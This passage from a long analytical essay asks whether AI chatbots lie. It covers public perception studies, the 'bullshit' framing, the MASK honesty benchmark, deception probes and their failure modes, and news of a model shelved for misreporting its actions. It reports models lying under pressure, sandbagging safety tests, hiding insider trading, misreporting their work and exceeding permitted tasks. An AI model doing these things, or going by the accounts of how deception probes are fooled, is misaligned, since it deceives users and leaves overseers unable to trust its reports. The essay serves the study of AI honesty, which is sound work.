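In early 2024 the researchers interviewed twelve of these people at greater length. Nine said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive anyone intentionally, because it isn't conscious. An engineer at a robotics company said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." The engineer doesn't accuse ChatGPT of lying, but "incompetence" still sounds like a criticism of someone who was supposed to know the answer.

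Eight of the twelve interviewees held the developers responsible, five the company that runs the service and four the users. The paper reports that only one person held ChatGPT alone responsible, but it also lists him among the eight who blamed the developers. With so few interviews, the exact numbers matter less than the fact that most of these people thought nobody had lied to them but still held somebody responsible.

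The participants had vague pictures of how ChatGPT works. Several described it as a tool that mines or scrapes data from the internet, and half could not explain why it gives false answers. But three of them (a solicitor, a marketing manager and a software tester) thought that it tries to produce something that sounds right whatever the question. This is close to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, though none of the three used the word.

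### Three robots and their owners

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, compared three ways in which a robot might mislead someone. Each of their 498 participants read one story:

- A care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but tells her that he will be home soon.
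- A cleaning robot in a rented holiday house secretly films a guest, who has no reason to think it can do anything but clean.
- A robot in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, to carry a couch and says that it will feel sore tomorrow, although it has no feelings. Anita tells it to stop and finds someone else to help her.

| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Named no other deceiver |
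|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria that her husband would be home soon | 55% | 23 | 79% |
| Filmed the guest | 73% | −75 | 20% |
| Complained of feeling sore | 55% | −39 | 75% |

The lie to Maria comes closest to a chatbot's false statement. In the story, the robot knew the truth. Yet only 55 per cent of participants called its behaviour deceptive, whereas nearly everyone thought that Ken had deceived his guest. The lie's kindness may explain some of the difference. Many participants justified it by saying that it spared Maria pain or prevented harm, and people may be reluctant to call something deceptive if they approve of it. There was no version with a human nurse, so we don't know whether people would have judged a person more harshly.

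Participants also wrote down whether anyone besides the robot had engaged in deception. For the hidden camera, 111 of 161 named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. For the lie to Maria, 36 of 169 named a programmer or developer, and most named nobody. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, a press article on the study, Brewer Gillham (2024) reports that people usually blame third parties such as developers for the deceptions they find unacceptable. That matches the responses only for the hidden camera, where participants mostly suspected the owner rather than a developer. They also disapproved of the robot that complained of soreness, but three-quarters named no other deceiver.

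The question was about who else had deceived Maria, which is not quite the same as who was responsible. Someone could think that only the robot deceived her and still hold its manufacturer responsible for building it that way.

When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 46 of those who had read about the robot that claimed to be sore mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive. Only 14 gave such an answer about the lie to Maria. People seem to think of programming more readily when a robot talks about its feelings than when it makes a false statement about the world.

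### Can people think that a machine lies but believes nothing?

In Kneer's experiment, 92 per cent of people said that the robot had lied when its statement was false. But participants in Chen and colleagues' studies rated language models near the bottom of the scale on a group of capacities that included holding beliefs. These judgements conflict under the standard definition of lying, because a model that believes nothing cannot lie, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) points out.

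Different people were judging different machines more than three years apart, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, the contrast is large enough to need explaining.

Turri and Turri's *Lying, Fast and Slow* reports five experiments in which a statement's falsity was related to whether people counted it as a lie. Similarly, in Kneer's results, the share who said that the robot lied fell from 92 to 64 per cent when its statement turned out to be true. That 64 per cent can't have been using "lie" loosely for any false statement that annoyed them, since the statement was true. They were most likely responding to the mismatch between what the robot thought and what it said.

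A better test would be an honest mistake, in which the robot wrongly thinks Mary has gone out and says so. In research on language models, *Did you lie?* (2026) classes a false statement that the model believes as a factual error, not a lie. If ordinary people called the robot's mistake a lie, they would be using the word loosely. Kneer did not test this version of the story. Five people in Banks's interviews spoke of both hallucination and deception, which suggests that some people do use such words loosely, at least in conversation.

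Another possibility is that people credit the machine with a minimal kind of belief, limited to the case at hand. To lie about Mary, the robot only needs to register where she is. It doesn't need convictions, or even a view about anything else. Chen and colleagues' participants may have made a similar distinction when they rated models high on knowing things.

Kneer cites three relevant studies. In one, people reasoned about robots much as they do about humans in standard tests of understanding other minds, although they were unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. In another, which he ran with Michael Stuart, participants could say that an AI system had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, but most ascribed real knowledge to it. In the third, people accepted that a painting by an AI system was art but denied that the system believed it was making a painting. What people ascribe to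 a machine seems to depend a great deal on the situation, which could also explain why Banks's participants saw much more deceit in the coin tosses than in the trip to Hawaii.

The sentence that says what Ken thinks again weakens this explanation. Participants may have accepted it as part of the story, as readers of Aesop accept that a fox is flattering a crow without having any opinion about the minds of foxes. Kneer could test this by leaving out the sentence and saying only that the hotel's system lists Mary as in her office.

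Finally, people who say that a machine lied may mean that its makers did. The survey by Zhan and colleagues seems to support this, since half of the respondents held the designers responsible. But a shopkeeper can be responsible for a wrong price tag without having lied, and half of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed blamed the developers while denying that ChatGPT deceives intentionally. When Rosero and colleagues asked specifically about deception, 79 per cent of those who read about Maria named only the robot. Kneer's data can't settle this, because he asked how much blame Ken deserved and didn't mention the hotel or the robot's manufacturer.

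Of these explanations, thin belief best fits Kneer's results, including those for accidentally true statements, which loose usage can't explain. Suspicion of the makers explains people's reactions to the hidden camera and their survey answers about responsibility, but not why they call a robot's own statement a lie. These conclusions are tentative, because no study has asked the same people whether a machine lied, whether it believed otherwise and whether its makers lied.

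### Is it all bullshit?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that "lie" and "hallucination" are both the wrong words for ChatGPT's false statements. They argue that a liar needs a view about what is true, and that somebody who hallucinates is misperceiving something. In their opinion, ChatGPT has no such view and misperceives nothing, because its purpose is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. It produces true and false statements in the same way, so calling the false ones a malfunction is misleading.

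"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, as when Frankfurt's orator poses as a patriot. The paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that it is also hard bullshit only if the system can have intentions. The distinction deals with one difficulty in applying Frankfurt to case C of the lamp example, where nothing inside the network settled the question of the refund, because a network with nothing to hide can still produce soft bullshit.

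Zhan and colleagues accept this view. They also write that language models cannot plan, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which Claude had "rabbit" ready before it wrote the line, although planning a rhyme is very different from planning to deceive.

One objection is that indifference is an attitude, so a thing with no attitudes can't be indifferent. A railway timetable has no attitude to its own accuracy, yet we don't call it bullshit. A defender could answer that the people who compile timetables do care about accuracy, and that their care shows in the result. That is fair, but it applies to chatbots too. Developers fine-tune them on rankings that favour honest replies, and some connect them to documents so that the answers will be correct. How much this care affects the output is a factual question that the definition of bullshit can't settle.

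The experiments with truth probes raise a more serious difficulty, because they suggest that a state that tracks truth can influence what a model does. If a "no refund" state normally guides the shop chatbot's answers, then the truth about refunds has some influence on them. A defender can reply that this isn't concern for truth, since a dishonest salesman also keeps track of the facts, if only to know which of his claims a customer could check. But a liar like this salesman isn't indifferent to truth, so the reply gives up the idea that a model must be indifferent to it simply because it learned to predict text.

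One word also seems unlikely to fit everything a chatbot outputs, since only case C of the lamp example looks like bullshit. A model's answers might depend on the truth when the question is about capital cities, but very little when a customer wants to hear "yes".

*Machine Bullshit* treats indifference as something that comes in degrees. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index to quantify a model's indifference to truth, and compares a model's scores before and after interventions such as fine-tuning on human feedback. One can see how such a number might work with a simple correlation. For each of many statements, take the model's confidence that the statement is true and record 1 if the model asserts it and 0 if it denies it. If r is the correlation between the two lists, then

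indifference = 1 − |r|.

Take four statements in which the model has confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These figures are invented:

| What the model asserts | r | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The two statements it is confident in | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The two it is confident are false | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and the last | 0 | 1 |

The formula measures bullshit rather than dishonesty because it uses the absolute value of the correlation, which removes any minus sign. A consistent liar therefore scores as low as a truthful speaker, since both choose their words according to what is true. This matches Frankfurt's contrast between the liar and the bullshitter. For a chatbot that says "Yes" to every customer, the correlation would be undefined because its answers never vary, so one would have to count it as completely indifferent by convention.

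Such a measure is only as good as its figures for the model's confidence, which must come from something other than the model's assertions. It also assumes that the model has something like a degree of belief, which many people who call chatbots bullshit machines deny.

*Machine Bullshit* also looks for types of bullshit in the text alone, such as empty rhetoric (flowery language that adds nothing) and unverified claims (confident assertions without support). This method is easier to apply, but it can't distinguish case B from case C. "Yes, you can get a refund on this lamp" is a confident, unsupported claim whether the network wrongly registered "refund" or registered nothing.

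### The refund in three pictures

Nobody has shown people the shop's false "Yes", asked them how they think the chatbot works, and recorded what they called the answer. The discussion below is therefore analysis rather than data. It covers which verdicts the customer could reach under each picture of the chatbot, and how she might react if she learned that the text the chatbot processed included the correct policy.

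| Picture | Possible verdicts on the chatbot | Possible verdicts on people | After learning about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | It is faulty | Someone entered a wrong record, by mistake or on purpose | The search failed, or someone tampered with the system |
| Next word | Its answer is a hallucination, or soft bullshit | The shop was careless to rely on it | No change |
| Mind | It lied, made an honest mistake or talked bullshit | Someone may have told it to lie | It probably lied |

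If the customer pictures the machine as looking up answers, any suspicion of dishonesty falls on a person. Learning that the right policy was there all along could make the customer more suspicious of the shop, because a database that holds the right answer but gives the wrong one looks as if someone has tampered with it. That suspicion would be mistaken in all three versions of the lamp example.

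She avoids that error if she pictures the chatbot as predicting the next word. She can accept that a likely reply contradicted a policy in the same text, and she may sensibly stop relying on the chatbot for anything that costs money. But if she thinks it only guesses words, she can't take case A or case B seriously. She would have no reason to ask whether the network had registered "no refund", even if fine-tuning had taught it to tell customers pleasing falsehoods and it was about to tell one to the next customer.

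Only the mind picture allows for all three cases, but it makes it easy to judge too quickly. A person who contradicts a policy they have just read is probably lying, so the customer may conclude that the chatbot is lying too and overlook cases B and C. She may also ask the chatbot why it lied and treat its apology as a confession.

She could avoid these mistakes by combining parts of two pictures. She would accept that the chatbot produces its answers one token at a time and that the network may or may not represent the facts as it does so. She would then look for evidence beyond the reply, such as whether the chatbot still says "Yes" when no customer is hoping for a refund.

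## How researchers test whether a model is lying

If a customer suspects that the shop's chatbot said "Yes" to please her, she could ask again in a way that gives it no reason to. Researchers test models for lying in much the same way, using hundreds of prepared questions, and they also look for signs of deception in the model's activations. Either way, they need evidence of what the model takes to be true, because a false answer alone could be a lie, an error or bullshit.

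### The same question with and without pressure

For *The MASK Benchmark*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to say something false. Each scenario concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which might cast it as a company's spokesperson and then put an awkward question to it. Its answer is the statement, S.
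2. Separately, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no matters it also answers two related questions. If all the answers fit together, they count as its belief, B. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
3. Another language model works out which version of the proposition S and B each support, and a program compares the two.

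If what a model says under pressure (S) contradicts its belief (B), the answer counts as a lie, whether or not B is true. A model that consistently but wrongly puts the poverty rate at 4 per cent counts as honest if it says under pressure that the rate is below 5 per cent.

"Belief" here means a stable disposition to answer questions in a certain way, which is less than most dispositionalists require. By the researchers' definition, a liar must also intend the hearer to believe the statement. They chose scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody and treated the intention as part of the scenario, rather than testing each answer for it.

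Of the ten models whose lie rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of scenarios, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 45 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdict agreed with theirs in 86 per cent of cases. That is good enough for comparing models, but about one verdict in seven would be open to dispute, which matters when judging whether a particular answer was a lie.

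### What a better score means

The headline figure is the share of scenarios in which the model does not lie:

honesty score = 1 − P(Lie).

Evasive answers and missing beliefs therefore raise the score. A model that is honest in 80 scenarios out of 100 and lies in 20 scores 80 per cent, and so does a model that is honest in 45, lies in 20 and dodges the question in 35. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers explained that a model that always evades should count as never lying, but acknowledged that some evasions are lies of omission, which the benchmark does not measure.

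Scores have since risen a great deal. On the 500 scenarios that the researchers keep private, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 49 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72 per cent. By September 2025, Scale AI's *MASK*, a public leaderboard, listed Claude Sonnet 4 at 95 per cent in reasoning mode. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a later version of the leaderboard, has a top score of 96 per cent. The newer models may be more honest, but they may also evade more often or recognise the test.

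The dishonesty rates that developers report depend heavily on what they count as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate on a modified MASK fell from 43 per cent for Grok 4 to 27 per cent for Grok 4.20. The company suggested better instruction-following as a possible reason, which most people would not call a gain in honesty. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, xAI stopped counting a response as a lie if the model was obviously and knowingly playing a role. Under this grading, Grok 4.5 had a rate of 0.67 per cent and Grok 4.6 a rate of 1.90 per cent. Because both the models and the grading had changed, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fall from 27 per cent was due to greater honesty.

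Companies may base release decisions on such numbers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, above the 50 per cent threshold in xAI's framework. The company replied, in effect, that the model was for coding and that the result raised no serious concern.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the more cautious phrase "inconsistent with knowledge" where MASK uses "lie". This describes the same result without implying that the model meant to mislead anyone. The report gives an honesty score of about 45 per cent for the Code World Model and 88 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. These scores are the share of responses that were honest, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

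Researchers can also change the test result by altering the model's activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding a pattern associated with honesty to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK score from 54 per cent to as much as 81 per cent. Something in the activations therefore affects whether the model's answers stay consistent with those it gives to neutral prompts, and a detector might be able to read it.

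### Probes for deception

Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe is supposed to detect a speaker's intention to mislead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one by giving a model the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after two different instructions. One instruction presented it as an honest person's statement and the other as a deceptive person's. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had been given. The wording of the statement could not help because it was the same in both cases, and the researchers left out the last few tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

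The researchers then tested the probe on more realistic cases. In one, a simulated trading agent hides its use of inside information from its boss. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96, even though its training examples were simple. It also flagged some completely honest responses.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of test cases. Their results varied much more, with an average AUROC of 0.69. The probe was almost perfect (0.98) on a game in which the instructions told the model to lie, little better than chance (0.52) on sandbagging, and worse than chance (0.37) on MASK scenarios about well-known facts.

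Natarajan and colleagues suspected that "deception" covers several different things. They wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 types, including white lies, bluffing and concealment, and trained a probe on each. When they picked the best probe for each set of cases after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.80, and a probe for lying under pressure reached 0.70 on the well-known facts. When they had to choose one probe in advance, the average was 0.72.

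The researchers also tested whether each probe detected its own type of deception in new, artificial examples. The matching probe ranked among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 cases expected by chance. This supports some specialisation, though the types still overlap a good deal.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, while the subject of the statements explained only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But a probe might be detecting only the instruction to deceive, which a model has to process whether or not it goes on to deceive anyone.

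In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

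### Scores below chance

When a probe that worked in ordinary conversations scores below 0.5 on deceptive ones, the cause may be how the probe was trained. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers this as a simpler explanation than the model having learned to hide what it knows. If researchers train a probe only in situations where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the same as the answer the task calls for, so the probe could learn to read either.

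| Situation | True answer | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Training, truthful | Yes | Yes |
| Training, truthful | No | No |
| Test, deceptive | Yes | No |
| Test, deceptive | No | Yes |

A probe that reads the answer the task calls for is right on both training rows and wrong on both test rows. Its AUROC on the deceptive cases would be close to 0, even if the network always represented the truth accurately. This doesn't directly explain the 0.37 that Natarajan and colleagues found, because they trained their probes on deceptive instructions as well as honest ones. But the Boeing answer suggests a similar confusion between what is true and what the role requires.

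Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes that were almost perfect on clean data, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, failed when the style of the text changed. Training them on varied styles brought the score back to about 0.98. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. So there may be no single "deception direction", even where a probe works.

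A high AUROC is also a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 false answers from a chatbot are lies, and a probe flags 9 of those lies and 5 per cent of the honest errors. It would raise about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them, or 15 per cent, would be for lies. These numbers are invented, but any detector of a rare event has this problem.

### The lack of certain examples

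To test a lie detector, researchers need some answers that are certainly lies and some that certainly aren't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody has enough of these. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, but plenty of misleading behaviour in nature doesn't have that aim. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One could test the dog by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it still whines, it is probably repeating a trick that has worked before. Researchers have fine-tuned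 a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. That model, too, seems more likely to be carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything.

The shop's chatbot might have learned to say "Yes" to polite requests the way the dog learned to whine. A useful test would be for a customer to mention that she has the refund policy in front of her, because a chatbot that says "Yes" for its effect on her would then have less reason to say it.

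Role play complicates these tests because researchers often rely on it to get models to lie. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face calm. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, the larger and newer ones mostly expressed doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have prompted the doubt.

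Sometimes a model contradicts itself because its instructions have changed what it believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Anyone who compared Gemini's answers with and without being told it was Qwen would find a contradiction and might record a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model's belief about itself had changed. To avoid this problem, MASK leaves out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but its method still depends on the model's belief staying the same between the neutral question and the pressured one.

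A model can also give a wrong answer as an awkward way of following instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer would help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. This admission makes it unlikely that the model meant to deceive him.

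Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in treating belief as something we ascribe in order to predict behaviour. This is easier with animals because we can usually guess what they want. If a dog wants food and ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know that the bowl is full. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so the same answer can fit many combinations of the two. A chatbot that can only talk also takes no actions that might expose a lie. A coding agent is a better subject because it also acts, so researchers can compare what it did with what it says it did.

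To get round these difficulties, researchers can look for any statement the model takes to be false, whatever its purpose. This category includes strategic lies, and examples are easier to produce. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines count. They can also read the model's written reasoning. If it contains a plan to mislead the user, the answer is easy to label. If it doesn't, the answer might still be deceptive, and a detector tested only on cases with written plans might miss it.

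### Deception without intent

Some researchers define deception by its effects, which avoids the question of what a model intends. Park and colleagues, in their survey *AI deception* (2024), define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) takes a similar approach and draws on biologists' work on animal signals.

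Under such a definition, a shop's chatbot deceives customers if it regularly promises refunds they can't have, and does so because fine-tuning rewarded replies that pleased people. This helps regulators and consumer groups, who can count the false promises and check whether those promises please customers, without having to find an intention in the network. The definition also covers harms that arise from habit rather than planning, such as when a chatbot flatters vulnerable users.

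But the definition doesn't separate the three versions of the lamp example, in which the network represents "no refund" (case A), wrongly represents "refund" (case B) or represents neither (case C). These faults would need different repairs. Teaching a chatbot to read policies better would help in case B but not in case A. The definition also leaves out single lies, since one false promise isn't systematic.

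A test for lying may ignore intent even when the definition behind it mentions intent. xAI describes lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", but calculates the lie rate from contradictions between answers. The rate therefore measures inconsistency under pressure. Treating it as a measure of lying requires further assumptions about role play and about what the model was trying to do.

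### Asking the model whether it lied

In *The MASK Benchmark*, researchers also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered under pressure and asked it whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 84 per cent of cases, excluding evasive answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the benchmark does identify lies.

If researchers ask a model whether it lied in an earlier answer, its reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier answer is now part of the text the model processes. The model could work out from that text that the answer was false, as another reader could, without any access to the state that produced it. Researchers could test this by showing the same conversation to a different model and asking it the same question. If the two did equally well, the first model's reply would be a judgement about the transcript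 rather than an admission that it had lied.

Some experiments at Anthropic avoid this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text unchanged. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The text contained no clue, so these successes must have depended on the model's internal state. In the other trials, its report missed the injected concept.

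Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on lying. He inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the matching concept in Claude's earlier activations, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and might invent a reason for it. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on an internal trace of what it had been about to say, even when Lindsey had falsified that trace.

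In Anthropic's later experiment with the Jacobian lens, a model called a passage French but continued it in Spanish. This result also suggests that a model's reports reflect only some of its states. If the shop's chatbot says it knew the lamp was not refundable, it might be reporting an earlier state or only rereading the policy.

### When "deception" reaches the news

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report to give the company's reasons. The model had shown more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had fallen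 short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

The wording became stronger as the story spread. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* said the model was less reliable in explaining its actions, which is close to what Jain said. Gangwar (2026) went further in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, accusing the model of lying. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the article did not name them.

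Researchers can confirm an agent's false report more easily than most falsehoods, because they can compare it with a log of what the agent did. But the log doesn't show why the report was false. The model might have represented its actions correctly and reported something else, lost track of them in a long task, or written the sort of summary that usually follows finished work. The news reports describe the model's behaviour but give no evidence from its activations, so they are strong evidence that the model's report was inaccurate but much weaker evidence that it lied.

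OpenAI didn't need to settle this before shelving the model. Defining deception by its effects was enough for that decision, because false reports are a problem for users who rely on an agent's account of its own work, whichever explanation is right. But a reader of the headline who pictures a mind may imagine a scheming employee, while one who pictures autocomplete may dismiss the whole story as hype.

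### Testing the shop's chatbot

Suppose the shop gives researchers a copy of its chatbot and the full text of the conversation about the lamp. Scoring the reply as MASK does would not help much, because the false "Yes" would count as a lie in all three cases. More than a quarter of MASK's private scenarios are about facts provided in the prompt, as the refund policy was here. Scale Labs explains that these scenarios have no neutral questions. They are scored on the assumption that the model believes what it has just processed.

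The researchers would have to add the neutral questions themselves and then look inside the network. These are the results to expect:

| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, several times, whether the policy covers the lamp | Consistently no refund | Consistently a refund | Answers vary with the wording |
| Use a probe on the original conversation | "No refund" | "Refund" | Neither |
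| Reverse the state that the probe finds | Other answers about the lamp change | The "Yes" becomes a "No" | There is nothing to reverse |

The neutral questions are easy to ask, but they could mislead. In case C, a direct question about the policy might lead the network to connect the policy with the lamp for the first time. It would then answer "No" every time, and case C would look like case A. A consistent "Yes" is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot gets the policy wrong even when nobody is hoping for a refund.

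The probe should be specific to refunds. Researchers could train it on many invented products and policies that the chatbot handles correctly, then test it on new ones with different wording. A general deception probe would be a poor choice because such probes' scores vary a lot between types of deception, and the Boeing probe reacted to an honest answer.

Case B is the easiest to establish. An honest error is the most reasonable conclusion if the answer becomes correct when researchers reverse the state that the probe finds, and if the neutral questions also produce a consistent "Yes".

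In case A, the researchers could show fairly convincingly that the answer conflicted with a state the chatbot uses elsewhere, for example when it lists items that can't be returned. To call the answer a lie, they would also have to explain where the "Yes" came from. They could run the original conversation a few hundred times. If most of the replies were "No", the customer got an unlucky sample. If nearly all were "Yes", they could vary what the customer hopes to hear. If the answer changed with her hopes while the "no refund" state stayed the same, it would look very much like a falsehood told to please her. Someone who thinks lying requires a conscious intention could still refuse to call it a lie, and none of these tests would prove that person wrong.

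Case C is the hardest to confirm because it depends on finding nothing. The researchers could test for it by rewriting the policy so that sale items do qualify for refunds. In case A, the internal state should change with the policy even if the answer doesn't. If the answer stays the same and the probe detects no change, even though it works well on other customers' conversations, the chatbot probably said "Yes" without registering what the policy meant for this lamp.
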